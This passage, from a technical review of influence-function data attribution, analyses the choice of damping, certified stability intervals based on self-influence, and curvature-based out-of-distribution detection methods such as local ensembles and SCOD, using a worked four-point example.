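where γ is the localization strength. If the loss is quadratic, this is a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix (nH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. To first order, the covariance of two losses is then the product of their gradients with this matrix in between. This is the damped influence function with γ = nλ, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training examples, γ = 50 corresponds to λ = 0.001.

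The method also captures curvature effects that the usual formula leaves out. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was slightly higher than EK-FAC's for smaller sets of training examples and slightly lower for larger ones. It did worse than EK-FAC on a small fine-tuned language model, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

Methods that avoid the inverse still require a choice of damping strength, γ. Kreer and colleagues write that there is no rigorous account yet of how to choose it, although LDS stayed stable over a wide range of settings in their image experiments. A short sampling run probably adds implicit damping as well, since the parameters need many steps to move far along a flat direction.

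They also use a normalized score, the correlation of the two losses, which always lies between −1 and 1. This prevents inflated scores, but not changes of sign. In the undamped quadratic case, the correlation score between (0, 1) and each of the four training examples has a magnitude of 0.71, but it is positive for two and negative for the other two.

### Choosing λ for ordinary inputs

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured LDS over a grid of damping values λ for several methods, data sets and models. LDS typically rises with λ to a single peak and then falls. In one setting, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 roughly tripled the LDS of influence functions computed by conjugate gradients. The best value varied between data sets and models. Hu and colleagues also found that LDS was usually best at an intermediate λ. The error from random projection, however, keeps shrinking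 as λ grows, so choosing λ to make that error small would lead to too much damping.

Measuring LDS requires retraining the model many times, so *Taming* derives a cheaper indicator. Write

s_j = φ(test)ᵀ Q⁻ʲ C φ(test)

where C comes from the loss gradients of the training examples and s₂ is the mean squared influence. The indicator is

ξ = s₂ / √(s₁s₃)

ξ compares the weighted average of 1/(μ_k + λ) over the eigenvectors with its weighted root mean square, using weights t_k²μ_k/(μ_k + λ). It equals 1 if 1/(μ_k + λ) is the same in every direction that contributes, and falls towards zero if a few directions with little weight have very large inverses. As the damping λ grows, the inverses become nearly equal and ξ approaches 1.

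The paper proves that raising λ improves a metric closely related to LDS whenever ξ is below a second quantity, which also lies between 0 and 1 under a mild condition. Computing that second quantity would require retraining, so the paper replaces it with 0.5 and selects the λ at which the average ξ over a set of test examples is closest to 0.5. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes steeply with λ in that range.

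The tests covered six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a transformer trained on piano music. The selected λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. The selection method also worked for TRAK, although it was derived for a slightly different score. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently at any of the five quantiles tested.

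Default settings are much cruder. *Taming* lists a default λ of 0 for TRAK and 0.001 for LoGra, a method designed for large language models. The strength of a fixed λ depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, which makes the same λ a hundred times weaker. It also depends on whether the matrix is divided by n, because adding 0.001 to ΦᵀΦ instead of C makes the damping n times weaker. Kreer and colleagues report that EK-FAC worked well with its software's defaults, but they judged this mainly on standard benchmarks.

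### The same λ for an unusual input

All of these procedures choose λ using ordinary test examples. *Taming* proves that a little damping improves LDS, but the proof assumes that the squared component of a test gradient in every direction stays within a constant factor of the training average. Unusual inputs can violate this assumption badly. For (0, 1), the squared component along the second axis is 10,000 times the training average.

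The indicator ξ also behaves differently for unusual inputs. For an ordinary input like (1, 0.01) in the four-point example, ξ rises steadily with λ and reaches 0.5 at about λ = 0.0014. For (1, 1), ξ equals 0.5 twice, near λ = 0.0002 and again near 0.03, and the scores with the training example (1, 0.01) at these two values are about 34 and 1.3. For (0, 1), only one direction contributes, so ξ is 1 at every λ and cannot guide the choice of λ. Averaging ξ over a validation set hides these cases if the set contains few unusual inputs.

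Measuring LDS directly would not settle the question either. LDS does not depend on the overall scale of an input's scores, and when one direction dominates those scores, changing λ mostly changes their scale. The LDS of (0, 1) is the same at λ = 0.0001 as at λ = 0.01, although its scores are 50 times larger at λ = 0.0001.

Setting λ from the length of training avoids this difficulty because λ then doesn't depend on the test input. Wang and colleagues evaluated that choice only on test examples from the same data sets as the training examples, so its accuracy on unusual inputs is an open question. Choosing a separate λ for each input would make scores hard to compare across inputs, because each input's scores would assume a different penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their trained values.

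## Can the instability be bounded?

Damping changes the score, but another option is to keep the score and report how far it could move if the training data had been slightly different. In December 2025, Li and colleagues proposed such intervals for TRAK's scores. They call the order of two training examples certified if their intervals don't overlap, meaning that no nearby training distribution could reverse it. They certified 68.7 per cent of the pairs they compared on CIFAR-10, but none when they used the usual measure of distance. The mathematics shows why self-influence appears in a bound on instability, but the intervals cover fewer changes to the data than the word "certified" suggests, especially for unusual inputs.

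### Distance between training sets

Li and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how close two training distributions are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the least work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another, where work is the amount of dirt times the distance it moves. Each of n training examples holds 1/n of the dirt. In the four-point example, moving one point from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) shifts a quarter of the data by 0.02, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new training sets is 0.005.

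The distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training data include some with examples that the original data lacked, while some other distance measures only allow existing examples to gain or lose weight. Attribution has to account for new examples because anyone who collected the data again would get different ones.

Turning a distance into an interval requires a limit on how fast the score can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its steepest slope, the largest ratio of the change in its value between two points to the distance between them. Moving a share w of the data by a distance d adds wd to the total distance moved and changes the function's average over the data by at most wdL. Moving the data by a Wasserstein distance of ε therefore changes the average by at most εL, a bound that follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem.

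### How one example disturbs another example's score

An influence score is not an average over the training data, because it contains the inverse of Q. For small changes, though, the change in the score can be written as a change in an average. Suppose an example z gains a small share t of the data at the expense of everything else. C becomes (1 − t)C + tφ(z)φ(z)ᵀ, so Q changes by t(φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ − C). Putting this into the earlier formula for errors in Q, the score changes by approximately

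−t · [φ(test)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(z)] · [φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(train)] + t · φ(test)ᵀQ⁻¹CQ⁻¹φ(train)

The last term is the same for every z, so only the product in front, S(z), depends on z. S(z) is the influence score of z with the test input multiplied by the influence score of z with the training example. An example disturbs the score a lot only if it has large scores with both. To first order, moving the training data changes the score by minus the change in the average of S.

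Li and colleagues also derive intervals for convex models such as logistic regression. The formula for these models has extra terms because giving z more weight moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of the test input and the training example. For neural networks, they drop these terms and treat TRAK's features as fixed.

### Whitening the features first

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the interval is too wide to be useful. For the test input (0, 1) and the training example (1, 0.01), without damping, a training example at (x₁, x₂) has

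S = 10,000x₂ · (x₁ + 100x₂)

For feature vectors of length up to 1, the steepest slope of S is about 2 million, so moving the data by 0.001 would give an interval of 100 ± 2,000.

The slope is that steep only along the second axis, where the training components have a size of 0.01. Li and colleagues therefore replace Euclidean distance with what they call the natural distance,

d(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ(z) − φ(z′))]

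This is the Euclidean distance after damped whitening, which divides each component by √(μ_k + λ). Whitening turns the four training points into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a shift of 0.02 along the second axis into a shift of 2.

The bound follows in a few lines. Write a, b and ψ for the whitened feature vectors of the test input, the training example and z. Their squared lengths are self-influences and their inner products are influence scores, so S = (aᵀψ)(bᵀψ). Its gradient with respect to ψ is

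a(bᵀψ) + b(aᵀψ)

Each of the two terms has a length of at most ‖a‖‖b‖‖ψ‖. If R is the length of the longest whitened training vector, then

L ≤ 2 · √SI(test) · √SI(train) · R

where SI stands for self-influence. In the four-point example, √SI(train) and R are both √2, so the bound is 4 for the test input (1, 0) and 400 for (0, 1).

Li and colleagues also write that self-influence is "precisely the Lipschitz constant governing attribution stability", but their theorem gives an upper bound that contains the square root of self-influence. Over all whitened vectors of length up to R, the exact constant is R times the sum of √SI(test)√SI(train) and the magnitude of the influence score between the test and training examples. The bound is therefore at most twice the exact constant, which is a harmless overestimate.

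Their proof also treats the largest possible change in the score as exactly εL, but Kuhn and colleagues prove only that it is at most εL. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the two are equal when the function is convex and has a finite Lipschitz constant on the whole space. S normally meets neither condition because it is a product of two linear functions, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others and gets steeper with distance from the origin.

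*Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already measured errors in the model's own geometry. For models such as logistic regression, it bounded the difference between an influence function computed from n examples and the one that unlimited data would give. It measured a parameter error Δ by √(ΔᵀHΔ), where H is the Hessian for unlimited data, so rescaling the parameters does not change the measured error. The bound on the squared error shrinks as 1/n but is also divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H, so small eigenvalues can still make the bound loose. For a given test input, the resulting error in the predicted output change is at most the parameter error times the square root of the input's undamped self-influence, the same kind of factor as in Li and colleagues' bound.

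### The certification experiment

Li and colleagues tested their intervals on the ResNet-18 described earlier, with λ = 0.0001. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison of constants using a tenth of the images.

| | 50,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number of Q | 271,000 | 185,000 |
| Its square root | 520 | 430 |
| Lipschitz constant, Euclidean distance | 7.71 × 10⁷ | 1.48 × 10⁹ |
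| Lipschitz constant, natural distance | 1.01 × 10⁶ | 4.89 × 10⁵ |
| Reported reduction | 76 | 3,015 |

On the full data set, they certified 0 per cent of ranking pairs with Euclidean distance and 68.7 per cent with natural distance.

According to their theory, the reduction should be proportional to the square root of the condition number. The observed reduction is about seven times smaller than that square root on the full data set and seven times larger on the small one, although the two square roots are similar. The condition number alone can't predict the reduction, because the reduction depends on the units of the features. If every feature is multiplied by 10 and λ by 100, the influence scores, self-influences, natural distances and condition number stay the same, but every Euclidean distance grows tenfold and the Euclidean constant falls tenfold. If Li and colleagues had multiplied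 their features by 76 in this way, the two constants on the full data set would have been about equal.

The paper's headline figure, a 10,000-fold amplification of Euclidean sensitivity, also depends on the choice of λ. The figure is one over the smallest eigenvalue of Q. It also equals 1/λ, so the smallest eigenvalue must be close to λ. With λ = 0.01, the amplification would have been at most 100-fold.

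The same radius ε allows different disturbances under the two distances. In the four-point example, a Euclidean radius of 0.01 allows each point's second component to move to zero, which makes C singular. A natural radius of 0.01 allows those components to shrink by only 1 per cent. Much of the contrast between 0 and 68.7 per cent may therefore come from comparing large disturbances with small ones. The scores are the same in both cases, and whitening doesn't make them more robust.

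Whitening can still give a tighter interval for the same change in the data. Suppose all the second components shrink by 10 per cent, while the training example being scored stays fixed. This moves the data by 0.001 in Euclidean distance and 0.1 in natural distance. The score of (0, 1) with (1, 0.01) rises from 100 to 123. The Euclidean interval is 100 ± 2,000, and the natural one is 100 ± 40.

The natural distance suits disturbances proportional to the spread of the data, as sampling error roughly is along any fixed direction. It is much less suited to noise of equal size in every direction, such as random projection error. Even a little of that noise along a small-eigenvalue direction produces a large natural distance, so an interval with a small ε doesn't cover it.

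### Changes outside the interval

The bound assumes that no whitened vector in the perturbed training set is longer than R. Without this assumption, training examples could move anywhere, and the first-order change would have no limit because the slope of S grows with the length of ψ.

This excludes the change that probably matters most for an unusual test input, which is adding training data that resemble it. Moving a thousandth of the four-point data from (1, 0.01) to (0, 1) changes the data by slightly less than 0.1 in natural distance, so it falls within the same limit as shrinking the second components by 10 per cent. But it lowers the score of (0, 1) with (1, 0.01) from 100 to about 9, far below the interval of 60 to 140. The change is excluded because the new examples have a whitened length of 100, while R is only 1.4.

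The interval is also a first-order approximation, even for data that stay within R. For example, halving the second components is a change of size 0.5 and raises the score to 400, but the interval at that radius runs from −100 to 300. A strict guarantee would need an extra term for the curvature of the inverse, or a proof that ε is small enough to ignore that term.

Fixed features are another limitation. In the experiment, the pretrained body of the network never changes, so if φ is the vector of last-layer activations, retraining does not change φ. But Li and colleagues define φ as an output gradient in their main text and as a loss gradient in their appendix. The loss gradient depends on the last layer's weights, which would change with the training data. If the whole network were trained, the activations would change as well.

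Moving one of 50,000 images by one unit of natural distance corresponds to an ε of 1/50,000. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.01 million, that already gives an interval of about ±20. One unit is probably short compared with the whitened training vectors. Their mean squared length equals the effective dimension, which could be as high as 5,130, so typical lengths could be around 70.

Suppose that every whitened vector has length 70 and points in a random direction in a space of 4,900 dimensions. The bound on L is then 686,000, not far from the reported constant, and typical scores have a magnitude of about 70. Replacing one training image with another corresponds to an ε of about 0.002, which widens the interval to about ±1,400. The intervals of two typical training examples would overlap unless ε were below about 0.00007, a small fraction of that value.

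Yet the effect of replacing one image would typically be about 0.1. The bound has to allow for a new image aligned with both the test input and the training example, but a random image is nearly perpendicular to both. Under these assumptions, the scores are much more stable against ordinary changes than the certificate guarantees.

Choosing ε large enough to include the true data distribution would be impractical. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it came from shrinks only as n^(−1/m) in m dimensions. For the 512 activations that enter the last layer, doubling the number of images would reduce this distance by only about 0.14 per cent. C is much easier to estimate because it contains only averages of products of features, so a bound stated directly in terms of errors in C could be far more informative about sampling error.

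Certificates for other measurements have a similar problem. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) studied dictionaries, which are sets of directions meant to match the features a model represents. They proved conditions under which a feature must still count as recovered after the dictionary changes. The resulting certificates held in every test, on toy models and synthetic data, and were informative for small changes. But they gave no guarantees beyond trivial cases between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, or even between two checkpoints of one training run. At the standard threshold, 55 per cent of features were recovered with some seeds and not with others. A comparable test of Li and colleagues' intervals would measure how far apart real variants of a training set are and check whether the recomputed scores stay within the intervals.

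A narrow interval also doesn't mean the score is accurate, because the interval is centred on TRAK's score, not on the true effect of retraining. When Li and colleagues removed the training examples that their method ranked highest on handwritten digits, test loss rose 2.1 times as fast as after random removals. In the small CIFAR-10 experiment, such removals did not consistently lower test accuracy. Both experiments test the ranking of examples, not the width of the intervals. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the error that Li and colleagues leave out, which is the gap between the predicted and actual effects of removing training examples. Their analysis covers influence functions and a single step of Newton's method on convex models. Their bounds need conditions only on the loss's local behaviour, whereas earlier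 guarantees required the loss to be strongly curved everywhere.

### The "OOD barrier"

Since the bound contains √SI(test), a test input with inflated self-influence gets a wide interval. Li and colleagues call this the "OOD barrier" and say the inflation is "semantically correct" because the model has no training data near such an input in feature space, so a small change in the data could completely alter which examples appear influential. But their plot of self-influence against distance from the training data doesn't show whether the rankings for distant points change more when the data change.

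Their own formula gives little support for the claim about rankings. Two training examples i and j have intervals that don't overlap when

|score_i − score_j| > 2ε · √SI(test) · R · (√SI_i + √SI_j)

When the angles between the whitened vectors are fixed, the scores on the left are also proportional to √SI(test), so this factor cancels. Inflated self-influence alone therefore does not make any ranking harder to certify.

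In the four-point example, (1, 0) has scores of ±1 with intervals of ±4ε, and (0, 1) has scores of ±100 with intervals of ±400ε. For both inputs, the intervals of the positively and negatively scored examples do not overlap if ε is below 0.25. The wider interval still matters to anyone who uses a score's absolute size, for instance to set a payment.

The angles make a ranking hard to certify. In the version with a third, unused axis, the input (0, 0, 1) has a self-influence of 10,000 at λ = 0.0001 and a score of zero with every training example. The intervals are about ±300ε around zero, so they overlap at any radius. Li and colleagues are right in this case, because a tiny movement of the data along the third axis would decide which example ranks first.

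Whether an out-of-distribution input meets the barrier therefore depends on where its self-influence comes from. A simple check is the ratio of its mean squared influence to its self-influence. The ratio is zero if all of the self-influence comes from unseen directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it comes from directions with eigenvalues well above λ. When the ratio is close to 1, the input's rankings are about as easy to certify as those of a familiar input.

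### Capping the self-influence

To avoid very wide intervals, Li and colleagues cap the test input's self-influence at twice the largest self-influence in the training set before computing the intervals. They call the cap "conservative" and say it prevents numerical instability. But a conservative interval errs on the wide side, and the cap makes intervals narrower by reducing √SI(test) in the bound while leaving the score unchanged.

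For the four points, the largest training self-influence is 2, so the cap is 4. The input (0, 1) has a self-influence of 10,000, and the cap shrinks its intervals from ±400ε to ±8ε. At ε = 0.1, the capped interval for its score with (1, 0.01) is 99.2 to 100.8. Shrinking the second components by 10 per cent moves the score to 123, which is outside the capped interval but inside the uncapped one.

The cap also undoes the cancellation in the ranking condition. It makes the intervals for (0, 1) 50 times narrower but leaves the spread of the scores unchanged, so the positively and negatively scored examples now appear safely ordered up to ε = 12.5. For the familiar input (1, 0), which the cap doesn't affect, the limit is still 0.25. The procedure therefore assigns the most confident rankings to the inputs that exceed the cap by the most, provided their scores are as inflated as their self-influence.

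This probably had little effect on the 68.7 per cent. The test images came from CIFAR-10, and the earlier formula for Gaussian features puts the average self-influence of new inputs from the same distribution only 11 per cent above the training average, so few test images are likely to exceed twice the training maximum. For inputs that do, it would be safer to report the uncapped interval or state that the method can't certify a ranking.

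### How stable is self-influence itself?

The width of each interval depends on self-influence, which also changes with the training data. Tajfar and Tajfar prove a limit on this change for training examples. Put the training features, divided by √n, into the columns of a matrix. What they call ridge leverage is then damped self-influence divided by n. If the matrix changes, an example's ridge leverage changes by at most

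3√3 / (8√λ) ≈ 0.65/√λ

times the operator norm of the change, which is the most that the change can stretch a vector of length 1. They also prove that no smaller constant would do. At λ = 0.0001 the constant is 65. Since ridge leverage lies between 0 and 1, the limit is informative only when the operator norm of the change is below about 0.015.

Their limit relies on the example being part of the matrix, so that its own features contribute to Q. It therefore doesn't cover a test input, which is not in the matrix. If the training data acquire a root-mean-square spread of s along the unused third axis, the self-influence of (0, 0, 1) falls from 1/λ to 1/(λ + s²). At λ = 0.0001, a spread of 0.01 halves it, from 10,000 to 5,000. The steepest slope of self-influence against s is 0.65/λ^(3/2), or 650,000 at that damping. Raising λ a hundredfold lowers the limit for training examples tenfold and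 this slope a thousandfold, so the choice of damping affects the stability of an unusual input's self-influence much more than that of a training example's leverage.

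## Does high self-influence mean the prediction is unreliable?

High self-influence means that the training data constrain a prediction only weakly. In linear regression, such a prediction varies a lot with the noise in the training labels, and an approximation from Bayesian statistics extends this result to neural networks. Experiments only partly support the link between high self-influence and unreliable predictions. Detectors based on self-influence flag many unusual inputs but can miss inputs on which the model is nearly always wrong.

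### Prediction variance in linear regression

Suppose the training labels come from a linear function plus independent noise with variance σ². Anyone who collected new labels for the same inputs would get different noise, different fitted parameters and therefore a different prediction. Without damping, the variance of the prediction over such repetitions is

σ² φ(test)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(test) = σ²s

where s is the test input's self-influence divided by n.

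In the four-point example, s is 0.25 for (1, 0) and 2,500 for (0, 1). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions have standard deviations of 0.05 and 5. The prediction for (0, 1) varies so much because the fitted second parameter is 25(y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄), which multiplies the noise in every label by 25.

Calling a prediction unreliable on these grounds also requires assuming that the linear model is correct and that σ²s is large compared with the tolerable error. Self-influence alone doesn't determine σ²s. With a million copies of each of the four points, (0, 1) still has a self-influence of 10,000, but s falls to 0.0025 and the standard deviation to 0.005, so the prediction is now precise even though the input is as unusual as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that epistemic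 uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, becomes less useful for detecting unusual inputs as the training set grows.

### Adding the input to the training set

Another way to see what s measures is to imagine that the test input joins the training set with some label y. ΦᵀΦ then gains the term φφᵀ, and the standard formula for such an update gives the input's leverage in the enlarged set:

s − s²/(1 + s) = s/(1 + s)

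The leverage is the fraction of the gap between the old prediction and y that refitting the model closes. For (0, 1), the leverage is 2,500/2,501, or 0.9996. If the model predicted 3 and the label turned out to be 10, the refitted model would predict 9.997. For (1, 0), the leverage is 0.2, so the same label would move the prediction from 3 to 4.4. When one label can move a prediction almost anywhere, the existing data provide little evidence for that prediction.

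Predictive normalized maximum likelihood turns this thought experiment into a score. For each possible label, it adds the test input with that label to the training set, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to the label. If the training data clearly favor one label, these probabilities add up to about 1. If the model can fit any label equally well, the sum approaches the number of labels. In linear regression, the sum becomes an integral and equals 1 + s, because refitting divides the gap between prediction and label by 1 + s. That gives 1.25 for (1, 0) and 2,501 for (0, 1).

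Refitting a network for every label of every input is expensive. Fogel, Shapira and Feder (2020), in *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability*, therefore used an influence function to estimate the result. They multiply the model's probability for label y by

exp(ε g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_y)

where g_y is the loss gradient for that label and ε is a small weight, so the exponent is a self-influence computed with loss gradients. The approximation is worst for extreme inputs. In linear regression it widens the distribution of predicted labels by a factor of 1/√(1 − εs), which has no meaning once εs reaches 1. For (0, 1), that happens at ε = 0.0004.

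Fogel and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, with damping of 0.0001. The probabilities added up to 1.042 on average for 1,000 new digits and 1.518 for 1,000 pictures of clothing. A plain gradient step for each label, with no inverse matrix, gave 1.012 and 1.354, with more variation among the clothing images. But in a second task, with a network trained only on sixes and nines, the gap between the averages was larger for the gradient step (0.23) than for the influence function (0.15). The original ten-class network was also less confident about clothing to begin with, and its highest class probability averaged 0.74, compared with 0.99 for digits. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much the inverse matrix contributes. Fogel and colleagues left comparisons with other detectors to future work.

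### The Laplace approximation

Bayesian statistics treats the parameters as uncertain. A prior distribution describes which values are plausible before training, and combining it with the data gives a posterior distribution. For a neural network, the exact posterior is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to networks in 1992, replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior.

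Suppose the label noise has variance σ² and the prior gives every parameter a mean of zero and a variance of τ². With the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the exact Hessian, the variance of the prediction is

φᵀ(nC/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹φ = (σ²/n) φᵀQ⁻¹φ, with λ = σ²/(nτ²)

Damped self-influence is thus a Bayesian prediction variance, up to the factor σ²/n. The damping λ encodes the prior, and a small λ means large parameter values are plausible under that prior.

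The approximation is least reliable in the directions that matter most for unusual inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that neural networks are singular models, whose Hessians have no inverse. The prior makes the matrix invertible, but the variance in an unseen direction then comes entirely from the prior and equals τ² times the squared length of the component in that direction. The Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network, so it ignores quite different parameters that might fit the data equally well.

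### Predictions can be steady without being right

Real predictions often vary much less than these formulas imply. Most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector. In linear regression, this penalty produces the same matrix Q = C + λI, and the variance of the prediction over repeated draws of the label noise becomes σ²/n times the mean squared influence instead of the self-influence.

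The difference is large for (0, 1). Suppose λ = 0.01 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation τ of 0.5. The undamped formula then gives the prediction a standard deviation of 5, and the Laplace approximation gives about 0.5. Refitting the model many times with fresh label noise would give about 0.05, the same as for (1, 0).

The prediction is this steady because weight decay holds the second parameter near zero whatever the labels are. On average, the fitted parameter is only 1 per cent of its true value. The Laplace variance accounts for this error as well:

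(σ²/n) × self-influence = (σ²/n) × mean squared influence + average squared bias

Here the bias is the average error that weight decay causes, and the bias term is its square, averaged over true parameters drawn from the prior. For (0, 1), this term makes up 99 per cent of the total. So if true parameters are typically about 0.5 in size, the prediction is typically wrong by about 0.5, however consistent it is.

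The objection is still partly right, because the true parameter may be close to zero. In that case the prediction is accurate as well as steady, and high self-influence wrongly suggests that it is unreliable. Self-influence equals the expected squared error only if the prior describes the true parameters well, and nobody knows what prior would do this for the weights of a large network.

A fixed initialization can also keep predictions steady. Without weight decay, gradient descent never moves a parameter in an unseen direction, so networks that start from the same values all make the same prediction there. In a small-eigenvalue direction, the parameter barely moves. In the four-point example, the second parameter keeps 99 per cent of its starting value after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Such networks agree because they share a starting point. *TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues,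 2025) avoids this problem by defining epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the trained network's predictions over random initializations.

### Local ensembles

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) says a model is "extrapolating" when its prediction is underdetermined, meaning that many different predictions would be equally consistent with the training data. The paper aims to detect this without training many networks. When predictions are underdetermined, the Hessian is ill-conditioned, and methods that invert it break down. The paper argues that a poorly conditioned Hessian is not only a numerical problem but also "a clear signal of extrapolation".

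However, the condition number depends on the model and the training data, so it is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). It shows that some inputs would require extrapolation, but identifying them requires looking at each input's own gradient.

Madras and colleagues' score removes the components of the output gradient along the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and takes the length of what remains. Unlike self-influence, it does not divide by the eigenvalues. If the remaining directions are flat enough, moving the parameters along them barely changes the training loss, so the resulting networks form a "local ensemble" that fits the data about equally well. Madras and colleagues prove that, to first order, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the parameters move randomly by equal amounts in all these directions.

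Dropping the inverse weights makes the score much less sensitive to errors in the eigenvalues. With m = 1 in the four-point example, (0, 1) scores 1. If the second eigenvalue were estimated at half its true value, the self-influence of (0, 1) would double, but its score would still be 1. However, the score leaves out variance from well-covered directions. The input (100, 0) scores zero, although in linear regression its prediction has the same variance as the prediction for (0, 1).

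The choice of m now plays the role of λ. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain well, and if it is too large, the score omits some that the data constrain poorly. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) picked the smallest m at which the scores of all their test inputs began to settle, which was 12 for a small network that classified phases of a quantum system. When they randomly permuted the components of some test inputs, all of the permuted inputs had raised scores, but the loss at the network's own predicted label did not detect some of them.

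Madras and colleagues checked the score against real ensembles by training 20 networks with different random seeds on each of four small data sets. For every test input, they compared the average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the networks disagreed much more overall. A correlation of 0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the score is a rough substitute for training an ensemble.

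The score worked well when the cause of the underdetermination was known. Madras and colleagues added features that were combinations of two existing ones, then broke this relationship in some test inputs by drawing the new features separately. Each feature still had an ordinary value on its own. The score detected the broken relationship better than three methods based on the distance to the nearest familiar example. In another experiment, they started with 20 labelled images and repeatedly labelled the ten highest-scoring images out of 500. Error rates fell faster than with randomly chosen images, as one would expect if new labels have the most effect where the existing data constrain predictions least.

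### Failures on celebrity photographs

A harder test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "male" or "wearing a hat". Madras and colleagues trained each classifier to predict one attribute, using only images in which that attribute matched a second one. For example, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. In half of the test images the two attributes did not match, and the classifiers misclassified at least 90 per cent of these shifted images.

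The table gives the error rates and the AUROC of three scores for detecting the shifted images.

| | Male / glasses | Male / hat | Attractive / glasses | Attractive / hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, familiar images | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Error rate, shifted images | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Local ensembles, output gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
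| Low classifier confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |

With output gradients, the score did worse than chance on the task with the highest error rate. With loss gradients, it reached 0.770 on the same task, but this version resembles a measure of the classifier's confidence. Since test images have no labels, Madras and colleagues computed the score for each possible label and took the minimum, which tends to be largest when the classifier is undecided. The results are always within about 0.03 of those for confidence alone, so curvature seems to add little.

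An error rate of 98 per cent in a task with two classes means that the classifier was almost always predicting glasses. This may be why variance was so little help. Either the person's sex or the glasses could be used to classify the training images, but if glasses are easier to recognise, every training run may end up using them. The runs then make the same errors, so their predictions vary little. If the network's features mostly encode glasses, a woman with glasses also has features similar to those of the men in the training set, and therefore similar self-influence.

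The number of eigenvectors removed may be another reason. Madras and colleagues removed 3,000 eigenvectors for networks with 1.37 million parameters and gave the rest equal weight. Removing more improved the results on two of the four tasks but did not consistently improve them on the other two.

### Sketched curvature

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) returned to the Laplace approximation in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, SCOD, measures how much the network's output distribution would change on average if the parameters varied according to the approximate posterior. It calculates this average from a formula, without sampling parameters. For a network with one output and a noise variance of 1, the average equals the damped self-influence divided by 2n, with λ = 1/(2nε²), where ε² is here the variance of the prior.

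SCOD avoids inverting a huge matrix by rewriting self-influence as

φᵀQ⁻¹φ = (1/λ) [‖φ‖² − Σ t_k² μ_k/(μ_k + λ)]

Directions with tiny eigenvalues add almost nothing to the sum, so SCOD computes only the terms with the largest eigenvalues, which it estimates from a random sketch of the Fisher matrix. Leaving out a term amounts to setting its eigenvalue to zero, so the result is always too large, which Sharma and colleagues consider safer than a result that is too small.

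This formula is also closely related to local ensembles. If all the retained eigenvalues are far above λ, the bracketed term is the squared length of the gradient outside the retained directions, which is the square of the local-ensemble score. The prior then only rescales the scores, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the prior's variance hardly affected detection unless it was very small.

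They trained or obtained networks for six tasks and measured the AUROC for detecting unusual inputs. The entropy column uses the spread of the class probabilities that a classifier already outputs.

| Task | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | Five separate networks | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.870 | – |
| Angle of a rotated digit | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.788 | – |
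| Aircraft position on a runway | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 | – |
| Two digits | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Five digits | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 | – | 0.922 |

SCOD was most useful in the first three tasks, where the network outputs a number with no measure of its own uncertainty. For the classifiers, it improved on entropy by about 0.01 at most, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than entropy unless it used only the last layers. The gap between SCOD and local ensembles on rotated digits is surprising because the two scores are so similar in theory. Both methods used 50 eigenvectors there, so the gap probably comes from using the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian, or from retained eigenvalues that are not far above λ.

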